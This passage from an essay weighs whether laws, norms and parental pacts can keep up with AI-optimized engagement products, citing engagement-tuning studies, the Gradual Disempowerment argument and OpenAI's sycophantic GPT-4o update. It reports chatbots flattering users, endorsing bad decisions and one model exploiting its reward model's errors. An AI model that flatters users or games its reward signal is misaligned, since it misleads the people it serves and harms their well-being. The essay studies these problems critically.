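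But the early laws on companions require much less. Utah's 2023 social media law required parental consent and a nighttime curfew for minors. Technology companies sued, the legislature replaced the law a year later, and a federal judge then blocked the replacement. A rule that only requires a reminder passes more easily because it costs companies little. So societies now pass a first law much sooner, but they may not be any faster at passing one that changes behavior. There is no sign yet of a large, sustained fall in the use of AI companions or social media.

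### Cutting back without a law

Many people would like to use these products less. In a Pew Research Center survey in late 2024, 45 percent of American teenagers said they spent too much time on social media, up from 36 percent in 2022, and 44 percent said they had cut back. Forty-eight percent thought it mostly harmed people their age, but only 14 percent thought it mostly harmed them personally. In a 2025 survey by the British Standards Institution, 46 percent of people aged 16 to 21 said they would rather be young in a world without the internet.

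People have nothing at stake when they give answers like these, but Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested American college students' wishes with money. Students wanted an average of $59 to quit TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, quit together. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Many students evidently used the platforms mainly because everyone else did, and would have been happier if nobody had. Asking people only whether they like an app, or counting its users, would not reveal this.

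Some parents have made pacts to solve the same coordination problem. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, which began in 2017, parents promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when most children are about 14. The promise takes effect only once ten families in the child's grade have signed, so that no child is the only one without a phone. In 2023 parents' associations at all eight primary schools in Greystones, an Irish town, agreed on a voluntary smartphone ban during primary school. A British campaign, Smartphone Free Childhood, had collected more than 100,000 parents' signatures by early 2025. Nobody has tested whether children under these pacts are better off, and the parents who sign are probably stricter than average anyway.

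Adults who cut back usually report small benefits. In 2018, Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The break freed about an hour a day and made participants slightly happier, but they also knew less about the news. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than people who had stayed on it, so a temporary break can weaken a habit.

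In a 2025 study, Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 volunteers to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. On average, their attention, mood and mental health improved, but only about a quarter of them kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. A custom that depends on each person's resolve will probably not spread far without help from schools, employers or friends.

### Is this another moral panic?

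All these measures are based on the assumption that the products do serious harm. In a 2020 paper, the psychologist Amy Orben argued that societies go through the same cycle of panic with each new technology. In the 1940s, a researcher reported that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, but few people worry about radio dramas now.

In Orben's account, the cycle begins when many young people take up a new technology and adults notice how different their lives look. Politicians want to respond but don't know how, so they ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory carried over from the last technology, so they start again and spend years on basic questions such as how much time children spend with the new one. Before they reach a conclusion, a newer technology arrives and attention shifts to it.

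If she is right, some apparent counter-adaptations defend against harms that don't exist. In 1954, for example, after a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency and the Senate held hearings, American comic book publishers adopted a strict code that shaped what children could read for decades. The historian Carol Tilley later found that the psychiatrist had altered and exaggerated his evidence. A list of successful defenses against cigarettes and trans fat leaves out cases like this one, in which the alarm was false and the response did harm.

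The evidence that social media is harmful is much weaker than the evidence against smoking was in 1964. In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their well-being. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Part of even a small correlation may also arise because unhappy teenagers go online more.

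The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* helped inspire many phone bans, replies that averages over all screens and all children hide the problem. He and Jean Twenge find stronger links when they look only at girls and social media. He also argues that social media can harm children who don't use it by leaving them without friends to play with, an effect that comparing users with nonusers can't detect.

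A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few teenagers. If 2 percent of teenagers lost nearly half a standard deviation of well-being and the rest lost nothing, the harm to those 2 percent would be larger than the effect of many treatments for depression. Yet it would explain only about 0.4 percent of the differences in well-being among all teenagers. A trivial effect on every teenager could produce the same figure, so it can't settle the dispute.

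Better evidence comes from Facebook's early spread. The site opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) could compare colleges that already had it with similar ones that did not. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. The study's design is sound, and the effect is real but modest. The study covered college students using a website without an endless video feed, so it may be a poor guide to how TikTok affects a 12-year-old.

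Gaming researchers have a similar dispute. According to Zendle and colleagues, some scholars see a common behavioral addiction, while others see a "technology panic" in which heavy play is mostly a symptom of other problems or a way of coping with them. There is hardly any long-term research on AI companions.

On this evidence, social media probably harms some young people moderately and a few seriously, but Haidt's larger claim that it caused an international mental health crisis is unproven. Orben's history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but it can't show that any particular product is safe. Doctors who correctly warned about cigarettes in the 1930s also sounded like people who disliked a new habit of the young.

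### The cost of waiting

Waiting for settled evidence is also a decision, and its consequences depend on the measure. Suppose there is a one in three chance that a product does 30 units of harm a year, and that a restriction would prevent all of it but have drawbacks equal to 5 units a year. Acting now has an expected net benefit of 5 units a year (30 ÷ 3 − 5), so waiting ten years for proof would forgo 50 units. If the chance of harm is only one in ten, the restriction has an expected net loss of 2 units a year, and waiting is better.

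By this reasoning, fairly weak evidence can justify collecting phones at the classroom door, because the rule is a small burden and a school can drop it at any time. An age limit for social media needs stronger evidence, because it requires adults to prove their age too and can cut off isolated teenagers, such as gay teenagers in hostile towns, from the people who understand them. Banning a product for everyone would need far stronger evidence.

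In a 2025 article in *Science*, Orben and J. Nathan Matias argued that research on digital harms is too slow to hold companies accountable, partly because the companies control the data that scientists need. They proposed accepting a lower standard of evidence for a first response and testing remedies while research on the causes continues.

Governments could make the effects of these measures much easier to judge by introducing them in stages. A country that chose at random which regions began an age limit first would know within a year or two whether children there slept better or were less depressed. Australia's age limit began everywhere on the same day, as national Prohibition did in the United States, so researchers will probably argue about its results for as long as they have argued about Prohibition's.

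## Can these defenses keep pace with products optimized by AI?

New York passed the first law on AI companions less than three years after Character.AI opened to the public. At the pace Meta has reported for its chatbots, a company could release about 30 new versions in that time.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference in speed could become dangerous. Companies already run A/B tests, which compare how random groups of users behave with two versions of a product. With AI, a company could generate and test far more versions and discover human weaknesses sooner. People would also have less time to develop cultural "antibodies", which is also Graham's word for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect ideologies and conspiracy theories to evolve faster too, and warn that AI-driven content could become a much stronger superstimulus than today's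 social media.

The argument has five premises:

- Ideas, customs and products compete, and the ones that spread best survive, whether or not they do people any good.
- Until now people had to create them and pass them on, which kept change fairly slow. Communities with very harmful customs also tended to lose out to other communities, which limited the damage.
- AI can take over much of the creating, testing and spreading, and do it faster.
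- Whoever runs these systems will often select for engagement or influence rather than well-being.
- Societies learn to resist harmful things mostly through experience, and this learning will not speed up enough to keep pace.

The old limits on damage may never have protected individuals much. Cigarettes killed millions of people without causing any country where they were popular to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection was imperfect, but if it was very weak, losing it matters less than they suggest.

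The premise about learning matters most, because faster invention does much less damage if defenses speed up too. The main support given for it is a short list of online dangers, from spam to video game addiction, that people have slowly come to understand over a few decades.

### How companies tune chatbots

There is much better evidence that companies can test quickly and select for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement, which Meta measured by breadth (roughly the share of days on which people used the characters) and depth (the amount of use among people who used them at all).

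In each cycle, paid annotators picked the more engaging reply from each pair they were shown. Meta used their choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which reply people will prefer, and then trained the chatbot to produce replies that scored well. It then gave the new version to about 10 percent of users for seven days, while a control group of similar size kept the old one.

Meta released eight new versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks. Seven of them raised engagement, by as much as 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

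One version failed, and depth fell by 2.9 percent. The reward model had scored its replies higher 70.7 percent of the time in users' conversations but only 43.7 percent of the time in Meta's internal ones, a sign that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Meta still had to test each version on real people to find out whether it worked, so it could not improve the chatbot much faster than its weekly tests allowed.

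The tests show that people used the characters more, but not that they were worse off. Some of the increase may have come from ordinary improvements, such as the chatbot following its character's instructions in 85 percent of cases, up from 59 percent.

The basic method is inexpensive and dates from 2023 or earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had a chatbot write four replies at a time and send the one to which a small reward model gave the highest engagement score. Their tests usually lasted 12 hours, and the best version made conversations up to 70 percent longer. In a month-long test, another version increased the share of users who returned on day 30 by about 30 percent.

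More recently, AI systems have begun to redesign products themselves. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to improve Ash, a mental health chatbot. The agents analyzed thousands of conversations, looked for reasons users did not return, and rewrote the chatbot's instructions. The company had the new versions clinically reviewed, rejected any that did worse on tests of safety or flattery, and tried the rest on users for about 48 hours.

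After eight rounds, the share of users who returned the next day had risen by 13.2 percent. Combining the measured gains would overstate the rise, at 29.4 percent, because part of the winner's measured gain in a noisy test is usually due to chance. Only two of the eight tests gave a clear result on their own.

In another study of Ash, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) first tested changes on simulated users. Choosing replies only by how likely the user was to agree with the chatbot produced 95 percent of the predicted gain in return visits that a balanced mix of 26 signals produced. It also made the simulated users write shorter messages and reveal less about themselves. The simulation is imperfect, but when it and live tests both showed a clear change, they agreed on the direction 86 percent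 of the time.

These results support the worry that selecting for return visits can produce flattery, even if nobody intends it. They also suggest that companies will soon be able to discard most bad ideas without waiting for human users to try them. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a similar system for recommendation software, in which an AI agent proposes strategies and tests them on 10 percent of live traffic.

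### A simple model of coverage

A simple model makes the claim about speed exact. Let *L* now be the number of years a product stays in wide use, and *R* the number of years before an effective defense arrives. Assume the product does the same harm every year until the defense arrives and none afterward. The defense then protects people for a share 1 − *R*/*L* of the product's life, or for none of it if *R* is greater than *L*.

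The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Case | *L* | *R* | Protected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long-lived product | 100 years | 40 years | 60% |
| One short-lived product | 1 year | 5 years | 0% |
| A series of short-lived products, with one rule for all | 50 years | 5 years | 90% |
| The same series, with a rule that takes longer to agree on | 50 years | 20 years | 60% |

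In the second case, the product has been gone for four years by the time the defense arrives. A society that responds to such products one at a time never protects anyone. A class-wide defense changes *L* from the life of one product to the life of the whole class. If people use one companion chatbot after another for 50 years, a rule that covers all of them and takes five years to arrive protects people for the other 45.

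Broad rules also have gaps. American limits on flavored vapes, for example, covered cartridges but not disposable devices. If the five-year rule misses a fifth of new companions, the protected share drops from 90 to 72 percent (0.9 × 0.8).

The speed argument depends heavily on what counts as a new product. If each of Meta's versions is one, *L* is about five weeks and no legislature will ever catch up. But if they are all versions of a single product, the AI companion, the five-week cycle hardly affects a law that covers companions in general.

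Rapid tuning could still do damage in ways the model leaves out. Companies could find gaps in a rule sooner, and the harm could grow during any delay in responding. At a constant one unit of harm a year, a five-year delay allows 5 units. If the annual harm starts at one unit and doubles each year, the same delay allows 31 (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16).

### When everyone gets a different product

Rules that cover a whole class of products need public support, and personalization could make that support harder to build. Everyone in a restaurant could smell the same smoke and see who else disliked it. Two people who use the same companion app may be talking privately to very different characters, such as a flirtatious character and a therapist, so they have less in common to complain about. A parent who tries the app will not see what a child sees.

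Personalized feeds suggest that this obstacle is real but can be overcome. TikTok shows every user different videos, yet many students at the same college wished nobody there used it. People can form a norm about an activity, such as using a phone at dinner, without knowing what is on anyone else's screen.

A subtle pattern such as flattery is harder to spot, because each person sees only part of it and may think the praise is deserved. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI flattery, describes a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues that compared how 11 AI models and human advisers responded to people's personal problems. The humans approved of what the person had done 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. The difference became obvious only when researchers compared many answers.

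Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with 2,405 people. Those who talked with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize, but they also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relies on users' ratings will therefore tend to keep the flattery.

Warnings may not help much either. A 2026 paper by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, cited in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), reports that warning labels changed how people saw flattering AI but not its influence on them. Some people notice the flattery by themselves, and *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who reacted by using the chatbot only for practical tasks.

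Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that culture shapes the preferences people use to judge whether culture is harming them. People know when they have lost a job, but someone whose idea of friendship has slowly changed through years of talking to chatbots may not feel that anything is missing. Sahoo concludes that governments can't rely on elections, boycotts or public consultations to reveal this kind of harm, because these all depend on people noticing it.

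The worry is reasonable but hard to test, because Sahoo's theory predicts that people will complain least where AI has changed them most, and they would also complain little if AI had done no harm. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, the participants used it less afterward, which suggests that the habit had been sustaining the desire. A similar experiment with companion chatbots would help by comparing what people want before and after a break. Most American smokers say they want to quit, so people can have a very strong habit and still want to be free of it.

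### How quickly can a company undo a mistake?

Software companies have an advantage over distillers and cigarette makers because they can see within days how people use a product and can withdraw it from everyone at once.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that on Friday, April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, staff had recognized the problem, and that night they changed the model's instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

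OpenAI thinks several changes contributed, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal favored agreeable answers and weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

A response within days looks very fast compared with the 55 years it took to halve smoking, but the rollback solved only part of the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In A/B tests before the release, users preferred the flattering version and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it seemed wrong, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI had not tested for flattery before the release.

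According to the reporters, the restored version, from March, was also too flattering. It remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with a less validating model. So the company fixed the most obvious problem in days but took more than three months to deal with the rest.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises. OpenAI had not been searching conversations for signs of distress. When it later examined a sample, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, which would be about 560,000 people. Many of them would presumably have had symptoms without ChatGPT.

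Companies can therefore measure some harms within days, but only if they look for them. Rare harms also require very large tests. Suppose 7 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis in a given week, and a new version raises that to 10. By a standard calculation, a company would need about 150,000 users on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. A small company could not run this test, but ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, and the test would involve less than 0.04 percent of them. A short test of any size will miss harms that take years to develop, such as teenagers never learning to handle a disagreement.

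Companies can also bring back what they have withdrawn. Some users found the August model cold and felt they had lost a friend, and by October OpenAI was offering friendlier personalities again. That month the head of ChatGPT announced a "Code Orange" over competition and aimed to raise the number of daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

Some products can't be withdrawn. Meta built its characters on Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so other developers can tune their own copies in much the same way, and no company can recall those copies.

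### Can the defenses speed up too?

AI can also help people prevent harm. Zhu and colleagues used their simulated users partly to find harmful versions of Ash before real people encountered them. In one case, rewarding the chatbot for getting users to write longer messages made the simulated users more distressed and more prone to brooding. A regulator or university could use similar simulations to examine a company's product if it had access to the product and to some real conversations for checking the results.

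Users could have their own AI tools, such as an assistant that hides provocative posts or points out when a chatbot has agreed with everything for an hour. Spam filters already stop most junk email before anyone sees it. But email providers want to block spam, whereas a social media company loses money when a filter shortens people's visits, and it may be able to block the filter. These tools will probably need legal protection to become common. GLP-1 drugs show that a defense can also reduce appetite, whatever the new product, but nobody has shown that a drug can do the same for the desire for companionship or attention.

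Old norms can extend to new products. Distrust of nicotine helped reverse the youth vaping boom, and distrust of social media helped produce early laws on AI companions. This works best when people recognize that a new product resembles one they already distrust. A tutoring program that praises every answer looks like homework help, so parents who would limit a social media app may be glad to see their child use the program for hours.

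Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects more broadly that gradual scenarios, such as that of Kulveit and colleagues, include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows things down. People interpret what is happening to them, organize, strike and vote. Psychologists also describe reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened, which could turn people against software that seems to be managing them. Countries also have different institutions, so a worldwide decline along one path is unlikely.

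Much of the history of alcohol and tobacco supports this objection. Nonsmokers objected to smoke, and critics complained about OpenAI's flattering update almost immediately. But people also organize in favor of products they love, as users who missed the old ChatGPT did. Jedlička expects some people to become attached to AI and defend it, and admits that protests such as the machine-breaking of the Luddites, English textile workers of the 1810s, often had little lasting direct effect. Resistance makes the worst scenario less likely, but it can come too late or target the wrong thing, as it did with comic books. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since past recoveries don't guarantee another.

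### Acting before anyone has proved harm

One way for defenses to keep pace is to be ready before the product arrives, which makes *R* zero in the coverage model. Sahoo proposes citizens' assemblies that would set rules for AI in cultural life, but they would meet in 18-month cycles, which is too slow for software. New classes of product would therefore need permission before release, and the company would have to show that they were safe. Later products in an approved class would not need a new review.

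One of governments' less sweeping options is to require testing before release, which works best for harms that appear quickly and that testers have thought to look for. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as flattery as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It can abandon that promise under competitive pressure, whereas a legal requirement would bind both OpenAI and its rivals.

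Testing is also slow. Six-month trials of Meta's eight versions, run one after another, would have taken four years, while Meta released all eight in about nine months. A sensible rule might require a long trial for a new kind of product and a short one for each update, with another long trial if the updates add up to a large change.

A duty of care makes a company legally responsible for taking reasonable steps against harm it could have foreseen. The law doesn't have to list forbidden designs, so it can cover products that did not exist when it passed. It would suit cases in which employees saw the danger coming. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But courts usually decide what was reasonable only after someone has been hurt. The duty can even discourage a company from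 studying risks, because its research may become evidence against it, so a good law would require that research.

Governments could also limit what companies may optimize. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes a voluntary policy like this. The company says it does not measure success by time spent, though it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

A company forbidden to optimize for one target can usually find a substitute. In one of Irvine and colleagues' tests, selecting replies that users were unlikely to reject made conversations only 4 percent longer but increased the share of users who came back on day 30 by 25 percent. A ban on maximizing time would not have covered this method. Most of Meta's method would have remained legal under a ban on training with users' behavior, because its main signal came from paid annotators.

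*Position* (2026) proposes optimizing for people's well-being instead of their approval. Well-being would be a better target but is harder to measure. The makers of Ash chose return visits as a target partly because many users don't complete surveys about their symptoms, while the software records every visit. Rules about effects, such as how often a chatbot endorses a bad decision, would be harder to evade than rules about training targets, as long as outsiders run the tests and change the questions often.

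Outsiders need company data to do this well. Meta published its account of the characters in March 2026, nearly a year after the last test it covers. Access to data doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it can shorten the wait for evidence, which lasted decades for cigarettes and trans fat.

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month as they used it. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although unhappiness may also lead people to use chatbots more. The research was possible only because OpenAI agreed to cooperate. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to request data from the largest platforms, and other countries could extend the idea to chatbots. They would need strict privacy rules, because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else.

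Data access is probably the best of these options to start with, because it blocks no products and helps inform tests, lawsuits and later rules.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Society can easily change a new technology but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A ban on cigarettes in 1900 would have affected few people, but hardly anyone suspected then that smoking caused cancer. By 1950 there was good evidence that it did, but about half of American adults smoked.

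Software eases only part of the dilemma, because a company can change its code overnight but not the habits and income that have grown up around it. OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o met a strong backlash, which a 2026 TechCrunch headline, cited in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), described as a sign of how dangerous AI companions can be. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct later. For a chatbot, that could mean releasing it to a small share of users first and deciding in advance which results would lead the company to withdraw it.

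Acting early also means blocking some good products. Zhu and colleagues report that depression symptoms improved more in people who used Ash more. This doesn't prove that Ash works, because people who feel better may keep using it. But if it does work, a long approval process would harm people who can't find or afford a therapist. Large companies can also afford approval more easily than small ones, so strict rules could protect the companies that worry people most.

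Suppose companies develop ten new products. Nine would each do 5 units of good a year, and one would do 30 units of harm a year. Blocking all ten for two years prevents 60 units of harm but forgoes 90 units of benefit. A three-month trial that catches the harmful product but wrongly rejects one good one prevents the same harm over those two years and forgoes only 20 units of benefit, about 11 from the delay and 9 from the mistaken rejection.

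The short trial is much better here, but only because the harm appears within three months. Cigarettes would have passed it, because their harms take years to appear. When a product's harm may be that slow, it makes more sense to release it to a limited group, follow them for a long time and keep the power to withdraw it. This approach suits companion chatbots for young children, because the harm could be slow and a child who has to wait a few years for one probably loses little.
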